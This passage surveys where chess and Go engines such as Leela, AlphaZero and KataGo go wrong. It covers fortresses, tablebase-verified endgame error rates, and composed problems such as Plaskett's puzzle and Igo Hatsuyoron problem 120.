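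The forum member who ran these tests remarked that getting an evaluation near zero is much harder than finding the best move. Leela did not quickly reach such an evaluation on a home computer either. The game shows that Leela can build a fortress against the strongest opposition, but it is weaker evidence that Leela recognised the position as a fortress.

### Leela's transformer networks

Leela's newer networks appear to recognise some fortresses without search. They are transformers, which can relate distant squares directly. This should help them recognise fortresses, because a fortress holds only if every way in is blocked.

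*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes another game against Stockfish, in which Leela, using one of the paper's transformers, was losing but built a fortress and drew. Monroe and Chalmers later tested their largest network, which has 243 million parameters, on a position from that game. Its policy assigned 92.8 per cent to the only move that draws, and its value output put the chance of a draw at 76.3 per cent and of a loss at 21.5 per cent. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and gave White an advantage of 7. Its evaluation stayed above 3, which corresponds to a winning chance of over 99 per cent, for more than 100 moves.

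In a second example, Leela played Black and could trap a white rook by pushing a pawn to b4. The network ranked this move first, with a probability of 37 per cent, and gave Black a 40.3 per cent chance of winning. The researchers removed the white pawn on b2, which the trap depends on. This left Black better off in material, but the estimated chance of a Black win fell to 17.1 per cent and the probability of the pawn push to under 5 per cent. This is good evidence that the network was responding to the trapped rook, because counting material would have raised the estimate.

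Monroe and Chalmers chose these positions to illustrate their network's strengths, so the positions don't measure how often it succeeds. They also compared it with Stockfish, not with an older convolutional version of Leela, so the improvement could come from the transformer design, the network's size or better training games. Monroe and colleagues have since let the links between squares adapt to the position, partly because distant squares affect each other less when the pawns are fixed. The rating gain they report comes from whole games, so running Steingrimsson's altered fortresses on one of these networks would be a more direct test of how it handles fortresses.

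### Testing AZ on Penrose positions

The most detailed experiments used AZ, DeepMind's own program. Zahavy and colleagues assembled two sets of positions that test different things.

The Penrose set contains two positions by Penrose with many variations, other locked positions, and known fortresses. AZ has to evaluate each position to within 0.25 of the correct value after its search, on a scale where a loss is 0, a draw 0.5 and a win 1.

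To solve a position in the Challenge set, AZ has to find every move of a solution. In nine of the 15 listed positions, the task is to save a draw, usually by building a fortress. Six of the 15 come from Steingrimsson's study.

For these tests, the researchers trained AZ on batches of 1,024 positions instead of 4,096, which cut an experiment from a week to less than a day but made the program significantly weaker. They also randomly removed the record of earlier moves during training, because puzzles usually come without one. Each test allowed a million visits per position.

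AZ solved only 11.76 per cent of the Challenge set and 3.64 per cent of the Penrose set. The researchers then trained it again, starting half of its self-play games from the test positions. They did not give it the solutions, so it had to find them by playing. This raised its scores to 76.47 and 96.23 per cent.

The table includes three further changes, each added to the ones above it. The numbers of positions are inferred from the percentages.

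| Training | Challenge set | Penrose set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 2 of 17 (11.76%) | 2 of 55 (3.64%) |
| Half the games start from test positions | 13 of 17 (76.47%) | 51 of 53 (96.23%) |
| Games also start partway through solutions | 15 of 17 (88.23%) | 51 of 53 (96.23%) |
| More random choice of early moves | 16 of 17 (94.11%) | 51 of 53 (96.23%) |
| Different starting values of the move counter | 16 of 17 (94.11%) | 53 of 53 (100%) |

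The percentages do not all fit the set sizes in the paper's appendix, which lists 15 Challenge positions and 53 Penrose positions. A Challenge score of 11.76 per cent is impossible with 15 positions, but all the Challenge results fit 17. The first Penrose result fits 55 positions and the later ones fit 53, so the researchers may have changed the set between experiments.

The appendix also gives much higher scores for an AZ that never trained on the test positions. In its full configuration, which matches the published AlphaZero's performance, AZ solves 40.88 per cent of the Penrose set with a million visits and 28.89 per cent of the Challenge set. The Penrose score is over ten times the 3.64 per cent in the table, so the table's figure is a poor guide to how AZ at full strength handles these positions. The paper does not discuss how much of the difference comes from the fuller training.

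### Learning from the test positions

The high scores show that the network can represent the right answers and that self-play can find them when games start from the right positions. They do not show that AZ can solve new positions, because it had trained on these. Penrose, who had argued that human creativity is not entirely algorithmic, proposed his position to learn what is unique about the human brain. An ordinary learning algorithm solved the position by trial and error, so AZ's original failure does not support his argument.

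The three further changes address a different problem, which is that AZ may never try the right moves even when it starts from the puzzle. A solution can take many moves, and one mistake can ruin it. Starting some games partway through a solution lets AZ learn the later moves before it has found the earlier ones. Choosing the first 15 moves more randomly makes AZ less likely to repeat the same failed attempt. With these changes combined, AZ solved three more Challenge positions.

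The last change was to start some training games from the puzzles with the 50-move rule's counter at 20, 40, 60 or 80. These games had always begun with the counter at 0, so AZ had to play 100 half-moves before the rule gave it a draw. From 80, the draw is only 20 half-moves away, so the search can find it more easily. The network can then learn from these clearer results to predict a draw in the same locked position at lower counts too. With this change, AZ solved the last two Penrose positions.

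Before retraining, AZ's estimates for Penrose's original position were inconsistent. The policy gave every legal move the same probability. Before any search, the network's value predicted a win for White, who has only a king and four pawns, but after the search AZ predicted a loss. A preference for material can explain the predicted loss but not the predicted win. The network's value may mean little on a board so unlike its training games. After retraining, AZ evaluated the king moves as draws and the others as losses, both with and without search.

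### New variations and new positions

Zahavy and colleagues tested how far this learning carried over by splitting the Penrose set. In one experiment, they trained AZ on 36 randomly chosen positions and tested it on the other 17, of which it solved 15. But the set has many variations of the same few positions, so AZ had usually trained on positions very similar to those in the test.

In the other experiment, AZ trained on 36 positions and was tested on the remaining 17, which were Penrose's original position and its 16 variations. The training set included a different position by Penrose with variations, along with other locked positions and fortresses. This time AZ solved two of the 17 test positions (11.76 per cent). It had learned about the particular structures it trained on but almost nothing about fortresses in general.

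Of the 53 Penrose positions listed, 46 are draws, so a program that always answered "draw" would score 87 per cent. AZ scored about the same on the random split, 88.24 per cent, so it may have learned little more than to call boards of this kind drawn. In the second experiment, 15 of the 17 correct answers were draws, but AZ did not carry even this tendency over to an unfamiliar board after training on 36 positions that were mostly draws.

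More search did not help much with these positions either. Increasing the search from one million to 100 million visits raised the score of AZ in its full configuration on the Penrose set from 40.88 to 45.28 per cent. The same increase raised its score on 200 hard puzzles collected by computer-chess enthusiasts from about 32 to 66 per cent.

### A team of different players

Steingrimsson had suggested that a varied group of engines might solve more fortresses, and Zahavy and colleagues built such a group. Its ten players share a single network, and an extra input identifies which player is moving. Player 0 is trained only to win. The other nine are also rewarded for placing their pieces differently from the player most similar to them. The players therefore reach different positions in training, so a position unfamiliar to one may be more familiar to another.

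Each player searches the puzzle separately, and a simple rule then picks one player's answer based on how favourable and how certain that player's evaluation is. The researchers also report how often at least one player was right, which is an upper limit on the success rate of any such rule. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved. AZ and each player had 100 million visits, and the other two engines had 20 minutes per move.

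| Engine | Penrose set | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| AZ | 45.3 | 30.0 |
| Player 0 alone | 50.3 | 42.2 |
| Team, one answer chosen by rule | 49.7 | 42.2 |
| Team, at least one player right | 54.7 | 53.3 |
| Stockfish 15 | 56.6 | 51.3 |
| Crystal | 58.5 | 53.3 |

The practical gain on the Penrose set is about two positions out of 53, and player 0 achieves it alone. Player 0 gets no reward for being different, but it shares a network with nine players that do, so their games may have improved it. The researchers trained only one version of AZ and one team at this size, and a difference of two or three positions could be due to chance.

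The upper limit is higher partly because ten players get ten attempts. To separate the effect of variety from that of repetition, the researchers compared a smaller team of different players with repeated searches by player 0 on tactical puzzles from Lichess. The different players solved more, so variety helps on those puzzles. The researchers did not make this comparison on fortresses.

Some of the players solved Penrose's two positions without having trained on them, which AZ failed to do. But in 24 of the 53 positions, none of the ten players evaluated the board correctly, even with 100 million visits each. Every engine in the table also scored well below the 87 per cent it would have got by always answering "draw".

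## Errors measured against perfectly solved endgames

Computers have calculated the exact result of every chess position with only a few pieces left, so researchers can identify an engine's mistakes there without relying on human analysis. They have used these results to count Leela Chess Zero's mistakes in millions of endgame positions. A program that solves certain Go endgames has allowed a smaller test of KataGo.

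### Endgame tablebases

An endgame tablebase lists every legal position with a given set of pieces and records whether the player to move wins, draws or loses with perfect play by both sides. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that tablebases are usually built by retrograde analysis, which works backwards from the end of the game. The program first marks every checkmate as a loss for the player to move. It then marks a position as a win if at least one move leads to a loss for the opponent, and as a loss if every move leads to a win for the opponent. It repeats this step until it finds no more wins or losses, and the remaining positions are draws.

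A tablebase gives researchers a ground truth that the other tests lack. Unlike Lan and colleagues' examiner, it can't share the engine's errors, and unlike a consistency check, it shows which answer is wrong. Because it covers every position in an ending, researchers can also calculate an error rate without choosing examples.

### Leela in 20 million positions

Haque, Wei and Müller tested Leela this way in *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021). They used three three-piece endings and six four-piece endings, counting the kings as pieces. They left out endings that are nearly always drawn, such as king and bishop against king, and positions where every legal move leads to the same result. They counted mirrored and rotated copies of a position only once. This left about 20.7 million positions.

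A mistake is a move that turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. A slow winning move counts as correct, so an engine could keep a position won without ever making progress. The researchers left it to future work to measure how often Leela would run into the 50-move rule.

The study compared two Leela networks. The strong one was the best its training run had produced by May 2021, while the weak one had received only 60 updates since random play. The weak network was also smaller, so training alone doesn't explain the gap between them. Each network played first from its policy without search, then with searches of 400, 800 and 1,600 visits. Leela uses 800 visits in self-play.

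The table shows the strong network's mistakes in the four-piece endings, from Haque (2021), a longer thesis with the same title. Each side also has a king.

| Ending | Positions | No search | 400 visits | 800 visits | 1,600 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen v queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 | 24 | 6 |
| Queen v rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 | 18 | 1 |
| Rook v rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
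| Pawn v pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 | 129 | 52 |
| Pawn v queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 | 5 | 4 |
| Pawn v rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 | 73 | 26 |

With queen against rook, the policy alone made a mistake in about one position in 390, and a search of 400 visits reduced this to one in 34,000. Over all six endings, mistakes fell from 47,581 (0.23 per cent of positions) without search to 89 (one in 232,000) at 1,600 visits. In the three-piece endings, the strong network made five mistakes without search and none with it.

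Without search, the weak network made mistakes in 10 per cent of the four-piece positions. Even with a search of 1,600 visits, it made about 80,000 mistakes, more than the strong network made without search.

These rates count every position equally, however unlikely it is in a real game. They also combine drawn and won positions, which can have very different error rates. In queen against rook, the strong network's policy chose a wrong move in 2 per cent of the drawn positions but only 0.15 per cent of the won ones. The only mistake left at 1,600 visits was in a drawn position. But in most of the other endings, Leela handled draws better than wins.

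Haque also tested a harder ending, queen and rook against queen, on a 1 per cent sample with 830,716 usable positions. The policy alone was wrong in 1.86 per cent of them, and a search of 1,600 visits was still wrong in 0.028 per cent, about 65 times the rate in the four-piece endings. Haque concludes that errors increase with the number of pieces, but this was one ending, chosen partly because it was difficult.

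### Errors at rare solution depths

The researchers expected positions with longer solutions to be harder. They call this length decision depth. For a won position, it is the number of half-moves to checkmate if the winner plays the fastest win and the loser holds out as long as possible. For a drawn position, it is the longest forced checkmate that any losing move would allow.

Without search, the error rate depended more on how many positions had a given decision depth than on the depth itself. Depths with few positions had high error rates even when the solution was short. With a search of 400 visits, this relation disappeared. In queen against rook, the search corrected every mistake at shallow depths but not all of those at greater depths.

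A long win isn't necessarily hard to start. The longest win in the queen and rook against queen endgame takes 131 half-moves, yet Leela chose a winning first move both with and without search.

Haque and colleagues counted positions in the tablebase, not in Leela's self-play games, so their counts don't establish that the network fails on positions that were rare in training. A depth with few possible positions could still come up often in games, and one with many could consist mostly of positions that strong players avoid. Depths with few positions may also contain unusual tactics that would be difficult even with plenty of examples. Haque and colleagues list counting the training positions at each depth as future work.

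*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) gives more direct evidence from a small self-play chess program. To save computation, the program's developers left the last part of very long games out of the main training data and searched those positions less. The program then often failed to convert winning positions before the limit on game length. In the worst period, 27 to 32 per cent of games reached that limit, and their unreliable results made later training worse. So leaving endgames out of the training data can cause this kind of failure, although this program also searched less deeply and trained on unreliable results, and it was not Leela.

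### A win that takes 12,000 visits to find

In one position Haque and colleagues examined, White has a king on c4 and a pawn on c7, one step from promotion. Black has a king on a5 and a rook on b4, which is giving check. White wins by moving the king to d3 or d5. Leela moves it to c3, which only draws.

The draw depends on stalemate. After White's king goes to c3, Black plays the rook to b6. If White promotes to a queen on c8, Black moves the rook to c6, attacking the king and queen at once. If the queen takes the rook, Black has no legal move and the game is drawn by stalemate. If White's king were on d3 instead, the rook's move to c6 would not be check, and after the capture Black's king could go to b4.

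Both of the network's outputs are higher for the wrong move, c3, which only draws. The policy gives 32 per cent to c3 and 28 per cent to d3. The value output, on a scale from −1 to 1, is 0.91 for White after c3 and 0.85 after d3. The search therefore starts with a high estimate for c3 and spends most of its visits on it.

The move c3 has the highest average value for about the first 6,000 visits. After that, the average for d3 keeps improving, but Leela doesn't switch to d3 until about 12,000 visits, because d3 first has to make up for the visits it didn't get earlier. More search fixes the mistake, but it takes 15 times as many visits as Leela uses per move in self-play.

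### When search overrules a correct policy

In another position, Leela's policy picks the winning move, but search replaces it with one that draws. White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. White wins by pushing the pawn to d4, but with searches of up to 1,600 visits, Leela moves the king to b3 instead.

After the push to d4, both pawns race to promote. White promotes first, and the new queen gives check on d3, c3 and then a1. The check on a1, the 15th half-move of the line, comes when the black king and queen are on the same row, so the king has to leave the row and White takes the queen. Until around then, material is roughly equal and the network predicts something close to a draw, but from that check onwards its value for White exceeds 0.99.

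The search needs about 2,200 visits to find enough of those positions to sharply raise the average for d4, and Leela plays the move from 2,700 visits on. Before that, it relies on values of 0.11 after the pawn push and 0.15 after the king move, both poor predictors of the push's result. As visits accumulate, even a slightly wrong value can outweigh a correct prior.

However, the policy preferred the pawn push by less than one percentage point, so this position is only weak evidence that search overrode a correct network preference. A position with queen and rook against queen is better evidence. Both the policy and the value output favoured a winning rook move, which Leela chose for the first 36 visits. It then preferred drawing king moves from 37 to 80,187 visits, and finally chose a different winning move.

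Haque lists 19 four-piece positions where the policy's move was correct but search chose a wrong move at all three budgets. They make up at least a fifth of the 89 mistakes left at 1,600 visits, but fewer than one in a million positions. The sample of queen and rook against queen contained 27 more such cases.

Lookahead pathology occurs when deeper search leads to worse decisions. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) studies it in artificial games where every position is either won or lost. In the least forgiving of these games, every move except the best one turns a win into a loss. Deep in the tree, won positions are then almost as common after a bad move as after a good one, so an average over many positions barely distinguishes the two moves.

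They prove that N visits can make decisions worse even with perfect evaluations, if the exploration constant c is at least

√( N³ / (2 log N) ).

For 1,600 visits this is about 17,000, while the constants used in KataGo and ELF OpenGo are between 1 and 2. Nguyen and Ramanujan also use an older formula without a prior. The theorem therefore doesn't explain Leela's mistakes, although their experiments found the effect under a wider range of conditions. Haque's explanation, that the value output is wrong across much of the subtree, fits the two chess positions better.

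### The comparison with Stockfish

Sadmine, Husna and Müller extended the chess tests to Stockfish 15.1 in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (2023). They used 17 endings with three to five pieces, sampling 1 per cent of each five-piece ending. In the five-piece endings, White had two pieces against a pawn.

Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47 per cent of won positions and 1.67 per cent of drawn ones, compared with 1.32 and 1.07 per cent for Leela. Leela did better in most of the four-piece endings. Stockfish did better in the three-piece endings and in nine of the 12 five-piece groups, which count won and drawn positions separately. Bishop and knight against pawn was the hardest of these endings for both engines, and Leela's policy was wrong in more than 3 per cent of its positions.

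The comparison isn't entirely even. Stockfish's network evaluates positions and doesn't propose moves, so its choice without search isn't equivalent to Leela's policy. Both engines were also set to a rating of 2850, the highest that Stockfish's rating option offered. Stockfish deliberately plays some weaker moves when its strength is limited, so this setting may have added mistakes.

In four groups of positions where the engines had differed most, searching 400 positions greatly reduced both engines' mistakes, and Leela made fewer than Stockfish. But 400 positions is a tiny search for Stockfish, which needed about 200 times as many positions to match Leela in Fluri and colleagues' tests.

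Leela's error rates also differ between the two studies. In queen against rook, Sadmine and colleagues found 9,318 policy mistakes in about 940,000 positions, or 1 per cent, roughly four times Haque's rate for the strong network. They used a newer version of the engine but don't name the network, and they selected positions differently, so the higher rate doesn't show that Leela got worse.

They also checked whether the mistakes were related to White attacking Black's last pawn. In won positions with a rook against a pawn, Leela's policy failed in about 1.6 per cent of cases when the pawn was safe and 0.14 per cent when it was under attack. This is to be expected, since taking the pawn is often an easy way to win. Stockfish showed the opposite pattern with queen and rook against pawn, and was about five times as likely to make a mistake when it was attacking the pawn. This comes closer to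 a blind spot, because the errors cluster in positions that a beginner would find easy, but the error rate was still only about 0.4 per cent.

### KataGo against an exact solver

Go has no endgame tablebases because the board fills up during play, which leaves many possible late positions. Other solvers handle life-and-death problems, but *Analysing KataGo* uses one for endgames that consist of separate small fights. The solver first finds stones that the opponent can never capture and the territory they surround, which divides the rest of the board into independent areas. It searches each area separately, including sequences in which one player moves twice in a row there because the other may have moved elsewhere. It then compares how much each move gains and, if no move is clearly best, searches among the leading candidates.

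Most of the test positions come from 22 problems in Berlekamp and Wolfe's 1994 book on the mathematics of Go endgames. White moves first in each and can win by half a point. A second set has the same 22 problems with clearer boundaries so that the solver can handle them. The researchers made 126 more positions by letting the solver play out nine of these problems, and another 371 from simplified versions of the largest one.

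The table shows how often each of two KataGo networks, a strong one with 18 blocks and a weak one with six, chose a winning move. The figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

| Positions | Weak, no search | Weak, 100 visits | Strong, no search | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 original problems | 40.0 | 43.6 | 58.2 | 73.6 |
| 22 modified problems | 35.5 | 40.9 | 61.8 | 77.3 |
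| 126 from solver's games | 78.4 | 84.0 | 94.3 | 98.3 |
| 371 simplified positions | 95.8 | 97.4 | 99.6 | 99.7 |

The problems in the last two sets are easier partly because they often have four to ten winning moves, while most of the original problems have one or two.

The researchers then repeatedly doubled the number of visits, up to 102,400. The weak network improved slowly and solved only about 60 per cent of the original and modified problems at the maximum. The strong network improved at first and then got worse. Some of this decline could be chance, because KataGo's answers varied considerably between runs and one problem in a set of 22 changes the score by 4.5 percentage points.

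In the book's problem C.3, White's only winning move is K1, on the bottom edge. KataGo's policy gives it a probability of 10 per cent, less than each of three losing moves, and the search never chooses it, even with more than 200,000 visits. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) reports that KataGo put White's chances of winning at 30 to 34 per cent, although White can force a win.

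In the modified version of problem C.11, which has 29 separate areas, KataGo starts choosing a winning move at around 1,600 visits but switches to a losing one when it searches further. It gives winning and losing moves similarly high chances throughout, so its correct choice with less search may have been partly luck.

KataGo also played White against the solver from 120 positions in which White can win. It won 109 games (90.8 per cent) and lost 11, while the solver won all 120 when it played White. *Analysing KataGo* gives KataGo's search budget as 500 visits, but the thesis it is based on, Husna's *Analyzing KataGo* (2024), gives 100.

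Many of these errors would be hard for people to avoid too. According to Husna, Berlekamp used the theory to beat a Japanese champion from one such position, then swapped colours and won again. But some of KataGo's losses came from simple positions with long corridors, where the players take turns closing off a narrow strip of territory. The network hadn't learned the exact value of these moves and often chose a capture that gained slightly less, which is enough to lose a game decided by half a point.

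### Training on exact answers

Exact solvers can also supply training data. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained small AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp, in which players remove squares from a rectangular board and try not to take the last one. After ordinary self-play, the Connect Four program chose one of the solver's best moves 78.5 per cent of the time in full games and 58.9 per cent of the time in 56 random positions. These scores aren't comparable with Haque's, because Kong, Ram and Yu counted a slower win as wrong.

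The researchers then added a training term that rewarded the policy for matching the solver. In Connect Four, the scores rose to 84.9 and 76.8 per cent, but the program still played no perfect games in 60. The improvement was much larger in Chomp on a 10 by 11 board, where the share of correct moves in full games rose from 47 to 100 per cent, though the program still missed six of 35 random positions. Ordinary self-play had therefore left the Chomp network well short of what it could learn, but training on the solver's answers did not make it reliable in positions outside its usual games.

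## Composed problems whose key move the network overlooks

Composers of chess and Go problems look for positions where ordinary experience is a poor guide. The key move often gives away material or makes an ugly shape, and the reason for it may only become clear 20 moves later. Such moves nearly always lose in self-play, so a network learns to assign them a very low probability.

These problems are hard for strong players too, so missing one solution is weaker evidence that an engine has a blind spot than misreading a simple ladder, an error that a novice could see.

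### How a good move stays untried

By the earlier calculation, KataGo can need around 33,000 visits before it first tries a move with a prior of 0.001. Self-play is supposed to correct priors that are too low, with help from the random noise and forced visits that Wu added to KataGo's training searches. Most of the noise falls on a few randomly chosen moves, so on an empty board it raises a given move's prior by more than one percentage point in only about one search in 50. KataGo adds the noise only at the root, so a surprising move three turns into a variation gets no help unless a game reaches that position.

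The number of visits that KataGo forces on a root move is also small:

minimum = √(2 × prior × total visits).

In a 1,000-visit search, KataGo forces a minimum of about 4.5 visits to a move with a prior of 1 per cent. That is enough to show that the move is good if the network evaluates the next few positions correctly. If the point of the move is 20 moves away, the extra visits will probably repeat the bad evaluation. KataGo then removes the forced visits from the policy's training data, unless the search has found the move to be good. This is sensible because nearly all the moves suggested by noise are bad, but a deep sacrifice can go through training with its low prior intact.

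### Plaskett's puzzle

The Dutch composer Gijs van Breukelen created the chess problem known as Plaskett's Puzzle in the 1970s. It is named after the English grandmaster James Plaskett, who showed it to the players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987. Only Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, solved it, during a break in the park.

White begins with two knight checks, then on move 3 checks with the bishop from c2, which lets Black's king take the knight. White is already behind in material, and the sacrifice brings no benefit until White forces checkmate on move 15. In the original version, Black can avoid the mate, though White still wins. Placing one black knight on h8 instead fixes this flaw.

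Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, gave the puzzle to Stockfish 14 and Leela Chess Zero. After 77 seconds on the original version, Stockfish did not rank the winning first move in its top five and put Black ahead by 2.84 pawns. After 18 minutes it had found the move and put White ahead by 3.99. On the corrected version it found the forced mate after 24 minutes and about 1.9 billion positions. Stockfish searches moves late in its list less deeply, and the researchers think the bishop check came near the end because other moves keep more material.

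Leela did not find the mate in the corrected version with 60 million visits. Its policy gave the winning first move 7.4 per cent and a knight capture on e3 15.8 per cent. The capture then took 92.5 per cent of the visits and the winning move 7.4 per cent. (The paper names a third move, promotion to a rook, as Leela's best, but it can have had at most 0.1 per cent of the visits. By the usual rule of playing the most-visited move, Leela would have captured on e3.)

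The winning first move had a prior of 7.4 per cent, which is not tiny, and received about 4.4 million visits. Leela overlooked the bishop check two moves later; in its predicted line, White promotes a pawn at that point. When the researchers played the first move for it, Leela found the mate after 5.5 million visits. If the first move kept the same share of visits, it would reach 5.5 million in a search of about 75 million, so Leela may have stopped not far short of the solution.

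After the same hint, Stockfish needed to search about 500 million positions. Leela examined about a ninetieth as many, which Maharaj and colleagues count as a strength. But at the speeds the two engines reached on tournament hardware in March 2021, Leela's 5.5 million visits would take about 39 seconds and Stockfish's 500 million positions about three seconds. For the whole puzzle, Leela's failed search would take about seven minutes and Stockfish's successful one about 13 seconds.

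Plaskett's puzzle is a single example, and Leela's networks have changed a great deal since 2021. Maharaj and colleagues recommend building a larger set of composed studies to compare engines, which would show whether the puzzle is typical.

### Generated puzzles that delay Stockfish

The time Stockfish takes to find a move can also serve as a rough measure of how surprising the move is. Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, used this to train a network that composes puzzles. They first trained it on Lichess puzzles, then rewarded it for each new position that had one clearly best move and a high enough score for counter-intuitiveness. The score depends mainly on how deep Stockfish must search to find the solution, with a small deduction for captured material.

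The share of generated positions that passed both tests rose from 0.22 per cent before this second stage to 2.5 per cent after it. The rate among Lichess's own puzzles was 2.1 per cent. Eight strong players then rated a small selection of puzzles from 0 to 3. For counter-intuitiveness, automatically selected puzzles from the trained network averaged 1.98, compared with 2.05 for puzzles from chess books and 1.70 for Lichess puzzles.

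The players' ratings suggest that Stockfish's delay is related to human surprise, but the network also learned to cause delay in other ways. For example, it let the defender give meaningless checks, which make a position harder for an engine without making the solution cleverer. Stockfish does solve these puzzles after a delay, so they are not blind spots.

The score Feng and colleagues chose also tests a different kind of engine from Leela, because it uses only Stockfish's search and the captured material. They tried adding measurements from AlphaZero's search, but this did not bring the score closer to human judgement on a separate set of positions. A move that Stockfish reaches late because of how it orders and shortens its lines may still have a good prior in Leela's policy. Running Leela on the same puzzles at several search budgets would show how much the two engines' difficulties overlap.

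### Life-and-death problems with proven answers

In the most common composed Go problems, the player has to work out whether a group of stones can be saved. Programs can prove the answer to some of them. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* uses 106 problems from a dictionary by the Go master Cho Chikun, and its better solver proved the answers to 83 of them within five minutes each.

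The solver tracks the part of the board that each winning line depends on. Opposing moves outside that zone cannot change the result, so the solver does not have to examine them one by one. It stops searching a line when the stones are safe even if the opponent could play any number of moves in a row.

A network much smaller than KataGo's, trained on 2,946 other life-and-death problems, guides the solver in this test. KataGo was not part of the test, and *Analysing KataGo* compared it with a solver on endgames instead. The smaller network's errors are still informative, because they can be checked against a proof and the network uses AlphaZero's methods.

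The worst cases involved *ishinoshita* ("under the stones"), a rare technique in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones, then plays in the emptied space to capture the stones that took them. In one problem Black can live this way, but partway through the sequence the network gave White a value of 0.99, close to a certain win. In another, White has to sacrifice three stones in the corner. The policy gave the first move a probability of 11 per cent, its second-highest and high enough for the search to try it, but the value output then gave Black 0.99. The search eventually corrected this to −0.95. The proof took about 251,000 positions with one solver and 23,000 with another that stores and reuses patterns it has already proved.

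In the corner problem, the policy output suggested the sacrifice, but the value output scored it poorly. The researchers suspect that *ishinoshita* was too rare in the training data. An amateur 6 dan picked seven of the solved problems for close study because they were interesting, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. The published answer to one of the seven is incomplete, because the book gives a single correct first move and the solver proved that a second one works.

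### Problem 120 of the Igo Hatsuyoron

Inoue Dosetsu Inseki, the strongest recognised player in Japan at the time, compiled the *Igo Hatsuyoron* in 1713. Many players consider its problem 120 the hardest Go problem ever composed. It is a whole-board problem with 141 stones on the board and Black to play. The task is to find the exact score under best play by both sides. The professional Fujisawa Hideyuki and his study group spent 1,000 hours on it. Three amateurs later spent much longer and concluded that Black wins by three points.

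The main line of problem 120 contains a *hanezeki*, a very rare form of *seki*. A seki is a stand-off in which neither side can attack the other's stones without losing its own. A long tail of stones grows out of the hanezeki and winds across the board, while very large groups race to capture each other. One liberty can decide the race, and an early choice can matter 100 moves later.

Cassandra, one of the three amateurs in *AI & Igo Hatsuyoron 120*, tested Leela Zero and an ordinary KataGo network on the problem in September 2019. Cassandra let the engine search each position until one move had far more visits than the rest, then played the move from the known solution regardless of which move the engine chose, so an early mistake didn't spoil the rest of the test.

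Both engines found the opening sequence that creates the hanezeki, which had taken Fujisawa's group a long time to find. Then KataGo, as White, made a losing mistake by blocking the tail at J7 instead of connecting at H6. As Black, both engines tended to play inside the hanezeki too soon. In one position, Leela Zero captured three white stones there, which let White play on the vital point of the space where those stones had been.

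After Black plays R2 too early, Black's large group in the upper right is dead and White is winning easily. KataGo found White's correct reply but put White's chances at only 43 per cent. In a similar position, Leela Zero also found the reply and put White's chances at about 50 per cent. The search could therefore pick the right move even when the evaluation did not show that the move decided the game.

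Bill Spight, another forum member, pointed out that White's bonus could explain some of the errors. The engines assumed the usual 7.5 points, while the problem has none, and an engine that already rates its position as lost has little basis for choosing between moves. Cassandra thought the bonus made no difference because each mistake lost much more than 7.5 points. This argument is convincing for the mistakes that lose a large group, but less so for KataGo's failure to find a forcing move that affects only the territory in one corner.

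Igo Hatsuyōron 120 (2019), the website of the amateurs' research, gives three reasons for the failures. Networks are bad at judging large capturing races, their training probably never included a hanezeki, and they cannot learn while they search. After an engine reads out one variation, it keeps only a number for how well that variation turned out. The unchanged network then evaluates the same strange shape from scratch in the next variation, whereas a person who has understood the hanezeki once can use that knowledge in every later line.

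### A week of training on one problem

KataGo's developer reasoned that self-play makes a network good at whatever positions it plays from, so a network could learn this problem by playing from it. He started with KataGo's strongest network and trained it for a week on 28 graphics processors. He described the experiment in 2019 on the blog of his employer, the trading firm Jane Street.

About 70 per cent of the games began from the problem, and the other 30 per cent were ordinary games included to preserve the network's general strength. A sixth of the games on the problem began from its starting position. The rest began from positions in the amateurs' variations, of which there were more than 18,000, or in lines that KataGo had preferred early in the week. Because variations branch, late positions vastly outnumber early ones, so the developer weighted the choice of starting position to make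 every move number about equally likely.

KataGo received no information about which moves or results people considered correct, so it had to find the answers by playing, as AZ did when Zahavy and colleagues trained it from puzzle positions. White's bonus in each game was close to KataGo's current estimate of a fair value, so a single point could decide who won. Training also gave extra weight to positions where the search result differed most from the policy, since a good move in those positions is likely to have had too low a prior.

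The developer tracked progress through the moves KataGo suggested, though he could check only a small part of the variations. The mistakes that Cassandra had reported disappeared quickly. Around the middle of the week, KataGo wrongly evaluated one complicated fight as winning for Black, so for a time it avoided the hanezeki when playing White and often lost by five to ten points in more normal-looking games. It returned to the main line after it found the move that refutes Black's plan.

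One of the last moves to appear was the *guzumi*, a clumsy-looking black move in the upper right that one of the amateurs had discovered. KataGo began to recommend it strongly only in the last two days or so. The move gains just a few points, which hardly matter until the network can tell which of the large groups will die. This may explain the delay better than the move's odd shape does.

### What the trained network found

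KataGo confirmed most of the surprising moves that people had found and suggested three new ones for White. By the amateurs' count in *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120* (Cassandra, 2019), an unexpected atari reduced Black's win from three points to one, and a later bad-shape move made the game a draw. With all of KataGo's changes, White wins by two points under the scoring KataGo uses, or by one under Japanese scoring.

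The network was still unreliable on the problem. Jane Street reports that some of the network's evaluations proved far off when the developer played out the lines, and that it sometimes needed tens of thousands of visits to settle on the right move. What KataGo had learned also did not carry over well to a close variation of the main line. Igo Hatsuyôron 120 (2021) describes a side line where one exchange is played in a different order, which KataGo had apparently practised little. About half of a series of self-play games from this line contained mistakes, and more visits did not reliably reduce them.

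Others have continued the work with larger networks, including one that a KataGo user trained for nearly a year. Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *The Non-Main-Semeai Solutions* (2026) reports that three later networks, trained by two people in very different ways, all favour the capturing race and arrive at a two-point win for White, with a bonus of one point. They also found other lines with the same result. This agreement is good evidence but not proof, and the networks aren't fully independent, since one learned from another's games, and games against the third helped to identify its mistakes.

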